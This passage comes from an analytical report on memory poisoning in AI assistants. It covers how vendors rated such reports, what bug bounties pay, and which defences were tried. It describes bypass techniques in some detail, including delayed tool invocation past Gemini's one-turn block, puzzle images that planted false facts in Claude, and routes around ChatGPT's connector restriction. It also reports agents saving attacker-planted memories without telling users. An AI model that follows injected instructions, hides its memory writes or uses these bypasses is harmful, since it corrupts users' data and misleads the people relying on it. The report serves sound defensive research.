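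But users can't be relied on to check what they are told. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) reports a user study in which people seldom looked at the sources that AI assistants gave. Even with ChatGPT, whose sources they checked most, the hover rate was about 22% and the click rate 12%. Most were satisfied with the answers anyway. If the false information comes from the assistant's memory, there may be no source to click on.

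An autonomous agent removes even this weak check, because no person has to believe the false memory before the agent acts on it. The case for outbound controls justified delaying write controls only if $O$, the harm that poisoned memories do without stealing data, was small. The political experiment supports that assumption when an assistant mentions a brand name in passing. It is a poor guide to entries that change a dose, a bank account or an agent's instructions, and the laboratory tests show that models often act on such entries.

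## Is a planted memory a security flaw?

When a company receives a report of a weakness, how it classifies the problem affects which team handles the report, whether the company pays the researcher and whether anyone has to fix the problem. Vendors have often rated planted memories as less serious than data leaks, which helps explain why they fixed the leaks first.

### Two reports to OpenAI

OpenAI closed Rehberger's May 2024 report of planted memories as a "Model Safety Issue", but it fixed the SpAIware leak he reported in June. Both attacks relied on the same unguarded memory write.

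On Embrace The Red, Rehberger objected to the label. He argued that the attack damaged the integrity of the user's stored memories and all future conversations, and that it had "nothing to do with 'model safety'". He also wrote that he would like to understand OpenAI's reasoning.

OpenAI's label has some merit. Nobody broke into the user's account. ChatGPT had permission to save memories, and the software saved what the model sent it. The failure was that the model followed a stranger's instructions as if they were the user's, and developers usually try to reduce such errors through training. But the user had only given ChatGPT permission to remember things on the user's behalf. A stranger changed the user's stored data without permission, which security engineers ordinarily call a loss of integrity.

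OpenAI responded with a fix after Rehberger added a leak, but the leak wasn't the only difference between the two reports. By June OpenAI already had its url_safe check, which it could use to repair the macOS app, but it had no comparable repair for the memory write. The May report had also planted mostly harmless falsehoods. OpenAI may have acted because the leak was more serious, easier to fix, or both.

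A leak did not guarantee a quick fix either. When Tenable asked OpenAI for a security contact in December 2024, an automatic reply referred it to Bugcrowd, which runs bug bounty programmes (schemes that pay researchers for reporting flaws). A week later OpenAI asked for the details of the support ticket, and Tenable had to explain that it was reporting a security issue. Tenable's method could extract memories as well as plant them, but OpenAI had not deployed a fix when Tenable published its advisory.

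### Google's low rating

Rehberger reported the attack on Gemini's memory to Google in December 2024. He wrote on Embrace The Red that Google classed it as an abuse-related risk with low likelihood and low impact, though the ticket left open the possibility that the product team would fix it.

Google explained the rating in a statement to Ars Technica, which Fudzilla reproduced. Google rated the probability low because the attacker had to trick the user into summarising a malicious document and then triggering the hidden instruction, and the impact low because Gemini's memory "has a limited impact on a user session". It added that the attack was not a "scalable, specific vector of abuse".

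A March 2025 version of Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* defines an "abuse risk" as a product feature that can cause unexpected damage when someone uses it in an unexpected way. A security vulnerability is a loophole that requires a fix, whereas an abuse risk is often inherent to the feature, so Google would usually keep the feature and add protections against exploitation at scale. One example is a technique for flooding a business on Google Maps with fake reviews, but a report that one particular business probably has fake ratings wouldn't qualify.

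Under the rules, Google bases the probability half of the rating on what the attacker needs beforehand and how likely the victim is to notice. The impact half depends on the possible loss of privacy or money, other harm to users, and how many people use the product. Several of these factors counted against Rehberger's report. Gemini displayed a notice when it saved a memory, and only paying subscribers had the feature at the time.

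The argument about probability is reasonable but can go out of date. Rehberger thought getting a user to continue a conversation was probably not difficult, and he expected hidden instructions to become harder to spot as models handled longer texts. Since then, the companies that Microsoft caught planting recommendations have found a method that scales well, because one button on a website can reach every visitor.

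The argument about impact is weaker. A planted memory has little effect on most sessions because most are about something else, but tests by Pulipaka and colleagues suggest that, in a later Gemini model, it usually changes the conversation when its subject comes up. Rehberger also accepted that such attacks might be infrequent but said the effect on an individual user could still be significant.

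### Vulnerabilities named after the leak

Microsoft has patched at least two sets of flaws in Copilot that let attackers plant memories. It gave each a number in the CVE list, the public register of software vulnerabilities. Both sets also let attackers exfiltrate data.

Rehberger reported the first set in 2025, and Embrace the Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON* describes how he combined lasting memories with data theft, as he had with SpAIware. The security company Varonis found the other, a one-click attack on the consumer version of Copilot, and described it in *CoSnitch* (2026). According to United Nations University, CoSnitch had a severity score of 8.8 out of 10, Varonis reported it in December 2025, and Microsoft patched it on 18 August 2026.

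Microsoft titled its record for CoSnitch "Microsoft Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability", which covers only the leak. In the record, Microsoft tells customers that they don't need to do anything to resolve the flaw. United Nations University, however, warns that planted memories survived password changes, sign-outs and a switch to another device, and that the only reliable way to clear them was to review and reset Copilot's memory by hand. Both statements can be true, because a patch on Microsoft's servers can close the flaw for everyone without removing an entry that an attacker planted in July, and a user who read only Microsoft's record would have no reason to look for that entry.

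These two cases show that a record of an attack can describe the data leak, the most familiar harm, and omit the planted memory, which may remain after the fix. They don't show what Microsoft would have done about a planted memory if no data had leaked.

### Attack lists and the comparison with adware

Security specialists outside the vendors increasingly treat memory poisoning as an attack in its own right. MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems, lists it as AML.T0080, and OWASP's list of risks for AI agents includes it as ASI06. Nassi, Cohen and Yair demonstrated 14 attacks on Gemini's assistants and made permanent memory poisoning one of their five classes of threat. They noted that people often perceive the risk from this general kind of attack as low.

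PromptRiskDB's *Hacking ChatGPT's Memories with Prompt Injection* lists Rehberger's May 2024 demonstration as a case study and "persistence" as one of the attacker's aims. It links no CVE to the case, but this is weak evidence of how seriously anyone took the demonstration, because companies often fix online services without requesting a CVE number.

These lists show that attackers use memory poisoning, but not whether an assistant that accepts a planted memory has a flaw its vendor must fix. For example, MITRE's older catalogue of attacks on ordinary computers includes phishing, which can succeed without any bug in the email program.

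A similar limit applies to Microsoft's (2026) comparison of planted recommendations to the manipulation of search rankings and to adware, software that interferes with a browser or device to show advertising. Adware often arrives with something the user wanted, as the hidden instruction arrives with a requested summary, and it keeps promoting its products until someone removes it. Security companies remove adware even though it need not steal anything, so the comparison is a good answer to anyone who thinks an attack without data theft isn't a security matter.

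But security companies remove adware without necessarily calling the browser defective. The browser's maker may only have to help users find and remove the adware. The comparison therefore supports removing planted memories more clearly than it supports blocking the write. A planted memory is also harder to recognise than adware because it is a sentence the user could have written, whereas scanners can identify adware by its code. Microsoft does use the language of access rights when it defines memory poisoning as an outsider injecting "unauthorized instructions".

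### What a report would earn

Bug bounty rules are a more practical test, because they state which problems a company will pay to learn about. Google and OpenAI have both expanded their rules since 2024 to cover more attacks of this kind. The table gives the highest advertised rewards, before any bonuses.

| Programme | Does it cover a planted memory with no leak? | Highest reward for that | Highest reward for data theft |
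|---|---|---|---|
| Google's AI programme, from October 2025 | Yes, as persistent manipulation of a victim's AI environment | $5,000, or possibly $20,000 | $15,000 |
| OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty, from March 2026 | Possibly, if it leads to a harmful action | $7,500 | $7,500 |
| Microsoft's Copilot programme, as revised in April 2026 | Possibly, as "inference manipulation" | $8,000 | $12,000 |

Google's programme is the clearest example. Its earlier abuse rules already covered injections that changed a victim's account without the victim seeing it, but a report rated low on both scales earned a credit and no payment. A report rated one step higher on either scale would have earned $100 to $500. TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties* reports that two Google managers admitted the scope of AI rewards "wasn't always clear".

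The new scope still excludes prompt injection itself. According to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*, the program covers certain results of an attack, including persistent manipulation of the victim's AI environment and persistent denial of service. A planted memory that made Gemini refuse to answer could therefore qualify.

Google's reward for reporting a planted memory depends on how the attack is categorized. Particle.news' *Google Launches Dedicated AI Bug Bounty With Rewards Up to $30,000* lists a maximum of $5,000 for context manipulation, which seems the natural category. But Google pays up to $20,000 for attacks that modify a victim's account or data in its main products, and saved memories are arguably part of both.

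OpenAI (2026) created its Safety Bug Bounty for problems that pose real risks "even if they don't meet the criteria for a security vulnerability". The problem Rehberger reported in May 2024 could fit that description. The programme covers attacks in which a third party's text hijacks a victim's agent and makes it leak sensitive information or perform a harmful action. OpenAI doesn't mention memory, so a researcher would have to argue that saving a false entry is harmful in itself, or show the harm it does later. Briefly's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks* puts the top reward at $7,500, for severe, consistently reproducible problems submitted with clear suggestions for fixing them.

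The attack must also work at least half the time. This requirement spares OpenAI from chasing accidents, but an attack that fails it can still be dangerous. A hostile email that plants a false memory in only one assistant out of ten would fail the test, but if 10,000 assistants read it, about 1,000 would store the false memory. Rehberger's Google Doc attack might have met the standard, while his early web page tricks, which worked only now and then, probably wouldn't have.

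Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program* bases rewards on the severity Microsoft assigns and the quality of the report. Inference manipulation pays between $250 and $8,000, but low-severity flaws pay nothing. Microsoft excludes denial-of-service attacks, attacks that need extensive or unlikely user actions, and any pattern for which it is already investigating broad mitigations. It sends content problems to a separate channel for harm caused by AI. Microsoft could treat a false medical fact planted in a user's saved memory as either inference manipulation or a content problem.

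A separate programme for Microsoft 365 Copilot, the workplace version, paid up to $8,000 for either inference manipulation or information disclosure. But according to Microsoft, it ran for just a month in early 2026, was open only to participants in a hacking event, and paid nothing for flaws of moderate severity. At a 2025 event, Microsoft doubled the reward for prompt injections that stole a Copilot user's data without the user doing anything.

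Higher rewards for reporting data theft may be fair if theft usually does more damage. They also encourage researchers to look for leaks and to add one to any memory attack they find. Vendors then receive more evidence about leaks than about other harms, which can make leaks look like a larger share of the problem than they are.

### Stated reasons and suspected ones

OpenAI's explanation is much more general than Google's stated reasons for its rating. In a statement quoted in Movieguide's *ChatGPT Security Breach*, OpenAI called prompt injection "an area of ongoing research". It said that it deals with new techniques through defences in the application or through the instruction hierarchy, which trains the model to rank some sources of instructions above others. The statement doesn't explain why OpenAI didn't count the first report as a security vulnerability.

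According to Techzine's *A new hack corrupts Gemini's long-term memory*, Google left the underlying injection alone because no known way to extract data remained. This is the reporters' interpretation, which they don't attribute to Google, and it concerns an attack on data in Google Workspace, not Gemini's memory. The explanation fits what Google did, but so does the simpler one that Google had no good fix for injection.

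Vendors may also prefer repairs they can test. After fixing a leak, a vendor can rerun the attack and check whether any data reaches the server. Memory writes have no equally simple test, because a reworded injection may work where the last one failed. OpenAI's newer rules give this explanation some support. For problems outside the listed categories, OpenAI will consider a reward if the flaw leads directly to user harm and has "actionable, discrete remediation steps". Checking image addresses is such a step, but no comparable step stops a model from following injected instructions. However, OpenAI closed Rehberger's report two years before it wrote those rules, so they can't establish its reason for doing so.

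Vendors may also want to keep automatic memory convenient, and the confirmation prompts that Rehberger proposed for Gemini would make it less convenient. Google comes closest to acknowledging this trade-off in its general rule that features that could be abused often shouldn't be disabled. Neither Google nor OpenAI gave convenience as a reason for its decision on Rehberger's reports.

### Is it only misinformation?

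A low rating is easier to defend if a false memory is just another wrong statement from a system that already makes mistakes. Google's abuse rules excluded factually incorrect answers that a user produced "in your own session", but a planted memory is a change that a third party makes to someone else's account.

Some planted entries are instructions rather than statements, as in SpAIware and the denial-of-service attack in Embrace the Red's *Sorry, ChatGPT Is Under Maintenance*. An attacker who deletes a true memory also hasn't told the user anything false.

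Even a false statement can weaken a user's security. United Nations University notes that a poisoned memory could lead Copilot to present a genuine security warning as harmless. A user who trusted that answer might leave an attacker in their account, even though no control on outgoing data had failed.

When an agent can act, there is little difference between a false belief and an attack. d'Oleire Uquillas describes work by Atharv Singh Patlan, Peiyao Sheng and Ashwin Hebbar at Princeton on agents for blockchain services that can handle money. He gives the example of an imaginary assistant that has the user's credit card to book a flight. The next day it buys a yacht because it misremembers something someone once said on Discord, a chat service. Spending limits could stop the purchase, but the agent would still believe that the user wanted a yacht.

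The description fits best where the entry is trivial and the assistant can only reply to the user. Rehberger's Gemini demonstration planted false memories that he was 102 years old and thought the earth was flat. Researchers sensibly choose harmless falsehoods like these, but such examples can make the weakness itself look harmless. The same method could have stored a false bank account number for the user's landlord.

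## Can the memory write be guarded, and at what cost?

While closing outbound channels, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also shipped controls on what could enter memory, but researchers got false entries past all three companies' controls. Newer designs have stopped almost all simple attacks in laboratory tests, but they require the assistant to ask the user more questions and sometimes make it lose facts it should have kept.

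### Guards that vendors shipped

Google introduced its guard before Gemini had memory. In November 2023 Rehberger found that hostile content could make Gemini, then called Bard, use its flight, hotel and YouTube extensions, but not the extension that opens the user's email and documents. He explains in Embrace The Red's *Google Gemini* that Google had blocked that extension when Gemini had just read untrusted text, but only for one turn, meaning one message from the user and Gemini's reply.

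Rehberger got around this with delayed tool invocation. The assistant calls no sensitive tool while it reads the hostile text, so the block isn't triggered. The hostile instruction stays in the conversation, often because the assistant repeated it in its reply, and takes effect after the user's next message, when the block no longer applies.

In Rehberger's first demonstration, an email told Gemini to respond to the user's next request, whatever it was, by finding a document about cats in the user's files and printing it, and Gemini did so. When Google later gave Gemini a memory, it protected the memory tool in a similar way, and in December 2024 Rehberger reported that the same trick worked there too. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* now treats such conditional commands as a standard class of memory attack. In its example, the user says yes to an unrelated question, and the agent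 records that the user is exempt from two-factor login for 90 days.

Google told Nassi, Cohen and Yair in 2025 that Gemini users must now confirm risky operations involving Workspace data, several apps at once, or the control of devices. It didn't mention saving to memory.

OpenAI tried to keep untrusted text away from memory by using a separate browsing model that couldn't see the user's memories. Tenable got instructions through in that model's output, and the gap was still open in March 2025.

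OpenAI also barred ChatGPT from using its memory in a chat where it had used a connector, such as the one for Gmail. In September 2025 Radware found that ChatGPT could still read its memory first and use a connector afterwards. The restriction also didn't cover uploaded files, so Radware used one to plant a memory entry that directed ChatGPT to the attacker's email.

These blocks failed because hostile text had another route to the memory tool, or because the block ended too early. A block that covered every route and lasted for the whole conversation would have stopped the writes, whatever the text contained. The "no-untrusted-write" rule that Das and colleagues tested comes close. Vendors may have chosen narrower blocks because this rule inconveniences users.

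Microsoft filters prompts sent to Copilot for signs of injection, but its February 2026 report gave no success rates for the filter.

### Can the model protect its own memory?

Anthropic relies more on the model's judgement. In the instructions for its memory tool, it tells Claude never to store "verbatim commands" or sensitive data such as passwords, and to check for conflicts with existing entries. Its example of a forbidden command, an order to fetch a dangerous website with every message, closely resembles SpAIware. Rehberger wondered whether Anthropic had added the rule in response to his work.

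Rehberger tested Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026 and described the result in Embrace The Red's *Breaking Opus 4.7 with ChatGPT (Hacking Claude's Memory)*. He had ChatGPT draw a puzzle whose solution was a "fact" about the user, then asked Claude to analyse the picture. Claude solved the puzzle and saved four false memories: that the user was called Neo, was 43, worked as an astronaut at NASA, and liked ice cream and cookies. He used a new account because his own was full of conversations about prompt injection, which could have affected the result.

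Claude saved the false entries in 5 of 10 runs, even though its reasoning in all ten either identified a possible injection or questioned whether it should store the memories. With only ten runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 19% to 81%. Rehberger also found instructions harder to plant than facts in models like this one. Anthropic's rule against storing commands may help with that, but it doesn't cover false facts such as a wrong job or bank account number.

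Better-worded instructions can greatly reduce the number of false memories some models save. When Pulipaka and colleagues added a simple warning against saving memories from outside content, GPT-5.4 still saved 97% of the false memories about conversations, compared with 99% without the warning. They then used an automated search to improve the wording, which cut the rate to zero, or to 3% when the attacker adapted to it. The rates for GPT-5.5 were 1% and 15%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro saved no false memories in either case. The models still saved what users directly asked them to, so the improved instructions interfered little with normal use of memory. But they don't work equally well on every model, and attacks on Kimi K2.6 still succeeded 65% of the time.

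Developers can also train a model to ignore instructions in outside text. In July 2026, Zhang and colleagues tested one such model, Meta-SecAlign, against MEMGHOST, a language model they had trained to write the hostile emails in their study. They trained MEMGHOST on a practice agent, rewarding emails that made the agent save a false memory without telling the user. MEMGHOST then wrote a single email for each target, with no access to the victim's agent.

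Meta-SecAlign saved the false memory in 49% of cases. This figure covers only the save, not whether the user noticed or the agent later acted on the memory. It matches 53 out of 108 cases, which suggests it covers the whole benchmark, including the 52 cases MEMGHOST had trained on, so the rate on new cases could be lower. Even so, Meta-SecAlign's training didn't reliably prevent the save.

The developers of OpenClaw, the agent in most of the study's tests, objected to the set-up. Antipov (2026) writes in *Один имейл — и ИИ-помощник уже врёт вам*, a Russian news report, that they recommend having a separate agent with no access to memory or files read untrusted email and pass on only a summary. Zhang and colleagues didn't test this arrangement. It should help, because a summary leaves out much of the attacker's wording, but Tenable's attack on ChatGPT succeeded through a similar gap. The developers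 also pointed to a public contest in which thousands of hostile emails failed to extract a secret from an agent running Claude Opus 4.6. Antipov notes that the contest tested data theft, not false memories.

*Ask, Forget, Repair* (Motwani, 2026) has the most recent results, from six models run in November 2026 as an office assistant that handles payments and contact details. With no defence, planted entries later caused a wrong action in 2% of cases for Claude Haiku 5.5, 43% for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 93% for Llama 4 Maverick, an older model whose weights are public. The wording of the documents mattered a great deal. The five models other than Llama saved something from 34 of 290 documents that bluntly ordered them to ignore earlier settings. Sonnet saved something from 33 of 50 documents that simply stated that a detail had changed.

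This kind of caution also keeps legitimate information out of memory. GPT-6 Luna saved none of the eight genuine payment accounts that arrived in outside documents, and Haiku saved three. Suppliers do sometimes send a new account number by email, and a model that hadn't saved it didn't have it when the user asked for a payment.

### Screening each entry

Separate software can check an entry before it reaches memory, so that the decision to store it doesn't rest solely with the model that read the hostile text. Torres and colleagues built AM-Sentry, in which a model scores each proposed entry for usefulness and signs of danger. Without it, their attacks got into memory about 98% of the time. The strictest version of the check reduced this to an average of 15% with three of the four models they used. The fourth, the small Llama 3.1 8B, had trouble with the check's format and still let in 77%.

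A second check, run when the agent recalled an entry, reduced the success rate of the whole attack to below 12% for the three better models and to 20% for Llama. For most models, the check only slightly lowered the score for how closely answers matched a reference, by 0.01 to 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. But the attackers in the test didn't know about the check and didn't try to get around it.

Prompt injection detectors did much worse. When Torres and colleagues had a ChatGPT model check their emails for prompt injection, it detected 85% of those containing orders but only 6% of those containing polite requests or false statements. In the MEMGHOST study, a filter called DataSentinel missed 92% of the hostile emails. AgentDoG, which reviews everything an agent has done, missed 93% of attacks on OpenClaw and 40% of those on an agent built with Anthropic's software.

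*Utility Under Attack* (Karunanidhi, 2026) tested an even plainer attack on Aegis, a memory product made by Karunanidhi's own company. A model wrote 360 false statements as ordinary chat. One of them put the user's Spotify playlists at 15, when the real number was 20. Aegis refused none of the statements, although it caught 83% of indirect prompt injections in a separate test. The share of questions the assistant answered correctly fell from 85% to 30%.

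Karunanidhi argues that a better filter couldn't fix this, because only the number in the statement is wrong. A filter could catch the error only if it had the correct number of playlists, and then the assistant wouldn't need the memory. A check like AM-Sentry has more evidence to use when an email changes a colleague's address, because a new address is an obvious thing to treat as risky.

### False alarms

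A check on memory writes also has to deal with the fact that almost all writes are harmless. Suppose an assistant makes 1,000 writes, one of them malicious, and a detector catches 95% of malicious writes but wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones. It raises about 20 false alarms, and the number of false alarms for each attack it catches is

$$\frac{999 \times 0.02}{1 \times 0.95} \approx 21$$

If only one write in 10,000 were malicious, the number would be about 210. With the same detector, an alarm is less likely to indicate a real attack when attacks are rarer.

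Accuracy figures can hide this problem. *MemSentry* (Roy and Basu, 2026) describes a system that sorts proposed memories into those to accept, review or quarantine, and its best version was 91.7% accurate. In the example above, a detector that accepted everything would be 99.9% accurate but catch no attacks.

Whether 20 false alarms per 1,000 writes is too many depends on how often the assistant writes to memory. A chat assistant that saves five entries a day takes 200 days to make 1,000 writes, so its user would see a false alarm about every ten days. An agent that works through a busy inbox could make 1,000 writes in a week and interrupt its user about three times a day.

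The false-alarm rate also varies with the text. In Karunanidhi's test, Aegis flagged 1.5% of harmless sentences deliberately filled with suspicious words. It refused 109 of 124,462 ordinary chat exchanges, fewer than one in 1,000, because they seemed to contain passwords or keys.

The effect of an alarm also depends on how the system handles it. If the system holds the entry back without asking, the user loses about 20 legitimate memories in 1,000 and can restore any they want back. If it asks the user each time, the user has to notice the one real attack among about 20 false alarms.

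### Asking the user

A confirmation step like the one Rehberger recommended stops delayed tool invocation only if the app itself requests confirmation through a button outside the conversation, so that a "yes" in the chat doesn't count. The app should show the exact text it will save and where the text came from, then save only that text. PerMIT, a design Motwani describes, similarly releases an untrusted value only after someone has confirmed that exact value.

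People tire of such questions. Motwani cites a field study of browser warnings by Akhawe and Felt, which found that the share of people who clicked through varied widely and could be high. Motwani also cites Mitchell and colleagues, who argue that repeated requests from AI agents wear down the attention they depend on. In the Anthropic study of coding agents, only 13.6% of testers refused a clearly dangerous command. If people were as careless about memories, the detector in the example would alert the user to 95% of attacks and the user would stop 13.6% of those:

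$$0.95 \times 0.136 \approx 13\%$$

The same detector would stop 95% if it held the entries back. Approving a command during a coding task differs from approving a memory, so the 13% is only a rough guide. But it suggests that asking the user about every doubtful entry could be worse than holding them all back without asking, provided the user can recover them.

Another option is to save first and tell the user afterwards. Zhang and colleagues tested this by adding a sentence to the user's request that told the agent to report what it had checked and done. The rate at which MEMGHOST secretly planted a memory that later changed the agent's behaviour fell from 75% to 2% with OpenClaw and GPT-5.4, and from 48% to 23% with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The agents often still saved the false memory (68% of the time with OpenClaw), but they usually disclosed it. The user then has to read the report and delete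 the entry, and nobody may be reading when an agent checks email in the background. Software could list the saved entries more dependably than a model that has just accepted a false one.

ChatGPT shows users some of this information later, when it uses an entry. UD's *The Hidden Memory Problem in Every ChatGPT Conversation* (2026) reports that since 5 May 2026 users have been able to see which saved memories, past chats, files and Gmail messages shaped an answer, and to correct or delete them. This helps when a user can see that an entry is wrong, but it helps less when the entry is a plausible preference that the user can't remember stating.

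### Limiting what an entry can do

A provenance label lets the software postpone the question until the entry could cause harm. Motwani's version works like this:

1. When the user states a fact, the software marks the entry as trusted. When the model writes a note after reading an outside document in the same session, the software marks the note as untrusted and records which document it came from.
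2. The software never merges trusted and untrusted entries, and a value from the user outranks any other.
3. An untrusted entry can't start an action. If the user asks for a payment and the only account number comes from an untrusted entry, the software shows the number and its source and asks for approval.
4. If the user approves, the software treats the number as the user's own statement from then on.

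The model only suggests what to save and do, and the software decides what to allow. Motwani compared this defence with having no defence and with showing the labels to the model without enforcing them. Each model was tested in five runs of 60 sessions, with 150 planted entries in all. To measure the defence's effect on normal use, Motwani did separate runs with no attacker and recorded the share of requests the assistant completed correctly without involving the user.

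| Model | Attacks that worked: no defence | Labels only | Enforced | Completed without the user: no defence | Labels only | Enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 93% | 67% | 5% | 100% | 93% | 86% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 43% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 75% | 86% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 41% | 1% | 0% | 95% | 82% | 86% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 28% | 15% | 0% | 98% | 90% | 86% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 23% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 70% | 86% |
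| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2% | 1% | 0% | 89% | 75% | 86% |

Labels alone were enough for four of the models. They had little effect on Llama, and Terra used an untrusted entry in 145 of the 214 cases where it had no trusted one. A developer who relies on labels therefore depends on how a particular model responds to them, which could change with the next version. Enforcement removed most of that uncertainty.

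The 86% figure is the same for every model because of how Motwani designed the test. Of the 105 requests, 15 (14%) needed a genuine outside fact for the first time. Each of those facts took one exchange with the user, after which the assistant could use it freely. The number of exchanges therefore depends on how many outside facts the user relies on, not on how often they use them. Sonnet, Gemini and Haiku asked the user on their own, while Llama tried to use the memory entry and triggered about 10 approval prompts per 100 requests.

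Labels without enforcement were more trouble for the careful models. In that condition, the software merged the user's answer with the untrusted entries on the same subject and marked the result as untrusted, so the model asked again. More than half of Gemini's questions were about details the user had already given.

Motwani gave the simulated user a one-in-ten chance of approving a bad prompt, and these mistakes accounted for all of Llama's remaining 5%. With a user who approved half of the bad prompts, Llama's rate rose to 15%. The rate stayed at zero for Sonnet, Gemini and Haiku because they never tried to use the planted value, so the user had nothing to approve. Motwani didn't simulate a user as careless as the testers in Anthropic's study.

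These results are encouraging, but Motwani's planted texts were simple and didn't adapt to the defence, and the simulated user always knew the right answer. A real user who is asked for a supplier's account number might look it up in the attacker's email.

The rules also restrict only actions, so they leave advice unrestricted. Some of Motwani's requests asked the assistant to add an account number to a draft without paying anything yet. When labels were visible and only untrusted entries were available, Sonnet used one in 74 of 156 such drafts, and Terra in 107 of 114. The defence allows this, and the attack counts as successful only if the assistant itself makes the payment. A user who copied the number from the draft into their banking app would still pay the attacker. For a chat assistant that mostly gives answers, unrestricted advice accounts for much of the harm that remains after a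 vendor closes the outbound channels.

One way to protect answers is to make untrusted entries less likely to come up. Karunanidhi tested this in Aegis, which ranks memories by a weighted sum of their similarity to the question (weight $w_s$) and the trust in their source (weight $w_t$). The trust scores for the user's own conversation and for outside text differ by 0.7. An outside entry therefore ranks above a trusted one if its advantage in similarity exceeds

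$$\frac{0.7\,w_t}{w_s}$$

With the product's original weights of 0.15 and 0.60, the threshold was 0.175. The false statements copied the wording of likely questions, which gave them an advantage of about 0.32, so they easily exceeded the threshold and ranked highest. The setting made no measurable difference. Changing the weights to 0.35 and 0.45 raised the threshold to 0.544, and the share of correct answers rose from 30% to 48%.

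But the new setting also kept out almost all other outside information. In a test with no attack, where the correct information had come from an outside source, the share of correct answers fell from 86% to 4%. Karunanidhi suggests limiting how much of the recalled text can come from untrusted sources, so that this material neither crowds out everything else nor disappears. He hasn't built this. Motwani cites a similar loss in a study by Cerruti and colleagues, where filtering memories by source reduced unauthorised actions but cut legitimate ones from 93% to 53%.

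A correct provenance label may also fail to prevent a bad memory write. *Is it my preference?* (2026) describes an attack in which an AI agent publishes a post that truthfully reports its user's preference, and another agent that reads the post may save the preference as its own user's. Because the post is true and its source is correct, neither a content filter nor an ordinary provenance check would catch the error.

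### Expiry and rollback

Expiry limits how long a planted entry can stay in memory. In Motwani's tests, untrusted entries expired after 20 sessions, while facts the user had supplied or approved did not. Expiry still removed some genuine facts from outside sources before anyone needed them. Sonnet, Gemini and Llama always found the right detail without the defence, but with the full defence they couldn't find it for 1% to 4% of requests.

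The expiry rule has to cover the model's own notes. Motwani also tried a version that applied only to text copied word for word from a tool, and it made no difference for any model, because the model's summary of the hostile document was what persisted.

Rollback removes everything that came from a source after someone discovers it was malicious. At the end of each run, Motwani withdrew all the documents that had carried planted entries. None of the saved entries remained when labels were used, but 67% to 93% remained without labels, depending on the model, because the notes didn't record where they had come from.

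Motwani didn't measure how many good memories also disappeared. The labels applied to a whole session, so a genuine fact the assistant noted after reading a hostile document would disappear too. In MemSecBench, a benchmark Motwani cites, repairs often removed harmless memories along with malicious ones.

ChatGPT users have to do much of this by hand. OpenAI tells people who want to remove a remembered detail to delete the saved memory and the chat where they first shared the detail, and to remove it from the memory summary, other chats, files and connected apps. A user who discovers a hostile document must therefore work out which memories it produced.

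### Profiles without a moment to confirm

Asking the user to confirm memory writes suits a list of entries, each saved at a distinct moment, better than a profile drawn from past chats. Suppose a user asks about a knee injury in March, shares a hostile article about a brand of supplement in April and asks about running shoes in May. In June, a background process writes that the user is recovering from an injury and prefers that brand. The user never asked the assistant to remember either of these things.

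ChatGPT revises its profile in this way, and Claude summarises conversations daily and moves information into a profile, according to Embrace The Red. Asking the user to approve every change would interrupt them constantly with small edits. If they instead approved the whole profile once a month, they could easily miss one false phrase in a page of accurate text.

A background process also weakens checks made during the conversation. Pulipaka and colleagues point out that a separate memory manager has already taken in the hostile text by the time it runs. But a separate manager isn't necessarily easier to attack. When one decided what to save, the share of false memories about conversations that got through fell from 99% to 80% for GPT-5.4 and from 64% to 14% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

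Labels could replace the missing moment, but only if the rewriting preserves them. When the process combines the user's words with a stranger's, it has to label the result as trusted or untrusted. A trusted label makes the stranger's claim look like something the user said, which research cited by Motwani calls provenance laundering. An untrusted label also applies to the user's own facts, and in a study by Zhan and colleagues that Motwani also cites, this cut the task success rate to about 5%. Motwani's solution was never to merge trusted and untrusted text. A profile could do the same by keeping outside claims in a separate section with their sources, but it would then read more like a list than the smooth summary these systems write.

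For now, ChatGPT users can keep a suspicious file out of the profile by opening it in a temporary chat. AI Toolbox, which checked OpenAI's help pages in September 2026, reports that these chats never create or update memories. They can still draw on existing memories unless the user selects "Unpersonalized" before the first message. The precaution only works if the user already suspects the file.
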